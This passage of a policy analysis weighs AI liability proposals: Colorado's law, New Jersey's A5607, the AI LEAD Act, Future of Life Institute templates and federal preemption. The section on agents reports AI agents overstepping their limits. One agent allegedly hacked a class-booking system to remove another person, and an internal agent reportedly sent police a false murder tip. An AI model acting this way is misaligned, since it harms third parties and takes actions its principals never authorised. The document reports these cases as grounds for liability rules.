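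Colorado's law, which replaced a more controversial AI act in May 2026, divides damages between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases. Suppose a small lender uses a developer's model to screen loan applications, and the model unlawfully rejects people because of their ethnicity. A jury values the harm at $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the developer and 60% to the lender, which has only $100,000. The developer pays $400,000, the lender pays its $100,000, and the applicants go uncompensated for the remaining $500,000.

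If the developer instead had to cover whatever the lender could not pay, it would owe $900,000 and would have more reason to check for bias or turn away lenders with no money. Under Colorado's rule, the developer may find it cheaper to send deployers detailed warnings, so that a jury assigns the deployers more of the blame. Mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shifted blame readily, which suggests that this could work. The rule is therefore likely to change contracts and instructions more than release dates.

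Two federal proposals would create a duty of care, which is also a fault-based rule. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill that would require companies to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that this bill would also let the government block an unsafe release. The negotiators had not published the text by mid-September.

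The effect of such a duty on testing depends on how demanding the duty is. A duty that named particular tests might make developers more careful, as higher legal standards seem to have done for doctors in Frakes and Jena's study. One that required only "reasonable" precautions would leave courts to decide whether industry custom is enough, as they do now.

### Chatbots and models as products

New Jersey's A5607 would hold chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it covers companion, general-purpose and customer service chatbots, and applies to businesses that make chatbots available as well as to developers. Injured users could sue for actual losses and legal costs, and each violation of the bill's specific requirements could bring a $5,000 penalty.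 The bill passed its first committee on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and moved to the Assembly's appropriations committee.

The bill is based on a model bill written by the campaign groups Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. A similar Illinois bill, HB 5044, would treat chatbots as products and hold their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC (2026). EPIC's lawyers argue that companies will design safer chatbots if they have to pay for the harm their chatbots cause. By contrast, another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harms, but excuse those that had made reasonable efforts.

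A5607 would protect users, but the economic case for strict liability is stronger when the victim is someone other than the user. Adult users can at least decide what to ask a chatbot and whether to believe it. That argument is much weaker for a 14-year-old, and the deaths of teenagers prompted many of these bills.

The most likely effect is on what chatbots will do and for whom. One precedent is Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers, though regulators were also pressing the company. Another is the device makers that launched fewer but apparently safer products during mass litigation. Under A5607, a large developer would probably test its chatbot's answers about medicines and self-harm more thoroughly and refuse more questions on those subjects. A hotel that uses a chatbot to answer parking questions could not test it this way and might remove it.

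A strict rule in one state could affect the whole country. The consultant Ross Barnes told Giella that companies would build to the strictest state's standard instead of running fifty versions. This is plausible for training, since a developer usually sells one model everywhere. But refusals and age limits are easier to apply in just one state, so New Jersey's residents might lose some uses that people elsewhere keep.

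The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to AI more generally. Developers would be liable for defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous systems. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it would count as its developer, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable.

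Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the AI LEAD Act draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative legislators and businesses. One way to prove a design defect under the Act would be to show that a reasonable alternative existed. This test is close to negligence, so for design defects the Act would probably change developers' behaviour less than A5607 would. Its main effect might be to settle that AI systems are products, a point Garcia had to argue in court.

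The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a more detailed template for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The act would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model, and make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable for a defective one. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense would not cover the removal of safeguards if the developer had released the weights knowing that people would remove them.

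Unlike the other bills, this one specifies which precautions courts should look for. They would have to consider whether a person could approve each action of a model that works interactively. The florist's agent lacked this confirmation step. An approval button that nobody could realistically use would not be enough. Courts would also consider how broad and independent the testing was before release, and whether the developer repeated it after making the model more capable.

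Under the bill, a developer would have to keep its test results and logs for six years. If it could not produce them, a court could assume they would have counted against it. This would make it riskier for developers to avoid looking for dangers, which Ramakrishnan fears ordinary negligence law encourages. Compliance with regulations or industry practice would not be a complete defence, so developers would have reason to take more precautions than their rivals. But the bill would also apply to models released years before it took effect. A developer could stop running an old model on its own servers, but if the weights were already online, it would face new liability and could no longer take precautions.

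### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Institute's second template, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare the training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, with no defence that the model had acted unexpectedly. A catastrophe means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
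- substantial injury or illness of at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

SB 3444 uses nearly the same thresholds for deaths and property damage as the Institute's bill, but above them it would excuse a careless developer that had published a plan. The Institute's bill would make a developer pay for all the harm, however careful it had been.

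The deaths can be spread over twelve months and across all of one developer's models, so a chatbot found to have caused 100 suicides in a year could qualify. The families of the first 99 victims would have to rely on ordinary law until there was a 100th death, and the developer would have a strong reason to dispute each case near the threshold.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. It also says that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. Its bill would void any contract that shifts a developer's liability to someone else, and would exempt deployers, users, cloud providers and universities from the new rule, though not from existing law. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026) also favours treating AI as ultrahazardous, an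 older term for abnormally dangerous. Porcaro points out that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

Strict liability of this kind should lead developers to test more and release fewer models, as in the worked example. The evidence for more testing includes both theory and laboratory games, although the games showed only a small difference between strict liability and negligence. The evidence for fewer releases is almost entirely theoretical.

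The rule would probably affect models that anyone can download the most. Their developers would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by altered versions that they could neither monitor nor recall. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. The history of implants supports this warning, since suppliers abandoned a market that earned them little, and a free model earns even less. But some users would switch to models from developers abroad.

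Kahn also thinks strict liability might push AI companies to enter their customers' industries. A developer that is liable for whatever a hospital does with its model may prefer to sell its own medical product, because it can then control the safeguards. This could make individual products safer while leaving more of the economy dependent on a few companies.

The bill has two gaps. It applies only after a catastrophe, so it adds no liability when a model nearly causes one, whereas Weil would make developers pay for near misses. It also doesn't require insurance, so a developer without enough assets to pay the damages might still do too little testing, even though the bill doesn't cap them.

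SB 3444 and the Institute's product liability bill also lack an insurance mandate. This is surprising, because compulsory insurance is better supported by evidence than most of the rules in these bills, including evidence from Texas oil wells and Michigan fuel tanks. One explanation is that insurers are not yet ready to judge AI risks. Another is that companies able to train a frontier model can pay for most accidents themselves, though perhaps not for the ones this bill covers.

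### Agents that harm strangers

In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. According to Axios, the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person removed had no contract with the developer, suffered no physical harm, and lost at most the price of a class.

Several federal proposals from autumn 2026 concern third parties harmed by AI. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as a draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over what their AI agents do (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

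Theory supports this focus on third parties. If these proposals also covered purely financial loss, the florist's claim would be much more likely to succeed. Developers would probably respond by restricting what agents can do outside their users' own accounts, since that is where agents can harm third parties, but they might not delay releasing the models.

Liability has less effect on harms that are small or hidden. Hardly anyone will sue over something as minor as a fitness class. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. The company told the governments involved only months later, according to Kahn. Those incidents did little damage, and victims cannot sue if they do not know whose agent was responsible. On 9 October the administration told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. If they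 comply, victims can bring claims they would otherwise have missed, which will give developers a stronger incentive to be cautious.

A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would go further by making developers and operators of AI agents both civilly and criminally liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Supporters at a Senate hearing argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In the survey by Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, the threat of criminal punishment deterred law students far more than the threat of a lawsuit. Executives might react similarly if they can insure against damages but not against prison. The bill could also make developers too cautious, for example by leading them to stop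 offering agents that help companies find flaws in their own systems.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, because he wants new regulation as well as liability. The AI critic Gary Marcus also wants both, and in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) he objects to people who support liability mainly as an argument against regulation. The earlier example of two developers racing each other favours Marcus's view, because a rule requiring extended testing would bind both of them.

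### Attempts to override state law

Most of these proposals would have little effect if Congress overrode them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* reports that in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that uses federal funding and enforcement as leverage against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so supporters of a single national rule need Congress to pass it.

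Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). The Senate negotiators' bill would also override state AI laws. Blackburn's draft would override some state laws but let states give more protection. The three main federal proposals on frontier AI as of December, including the SAFE AI Act and a later bill of Trahan's, would leave stronger state laws in place.

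In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed writing the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Those laws mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, and they do not make developers strictly liable.

The effect of a federal override on caution depends mostly on whether it blocks ordinary lawsuits as well as state AI statutes. If Congress blocked A5607 but left negligence and product liability claims alone, developers would face roughly the liability they face today. If it blocked those claims too and required only a published plan in return, developers nationwide would have a shield like the one in SB 3444, but it would also cover harms far smaller than $1 billion. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks Blackburn's draft may preserve many general consumer protection claims. A company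 deciding how long to test its next model has to guess which rules will apply when someone sues over it, perhaps several years later.
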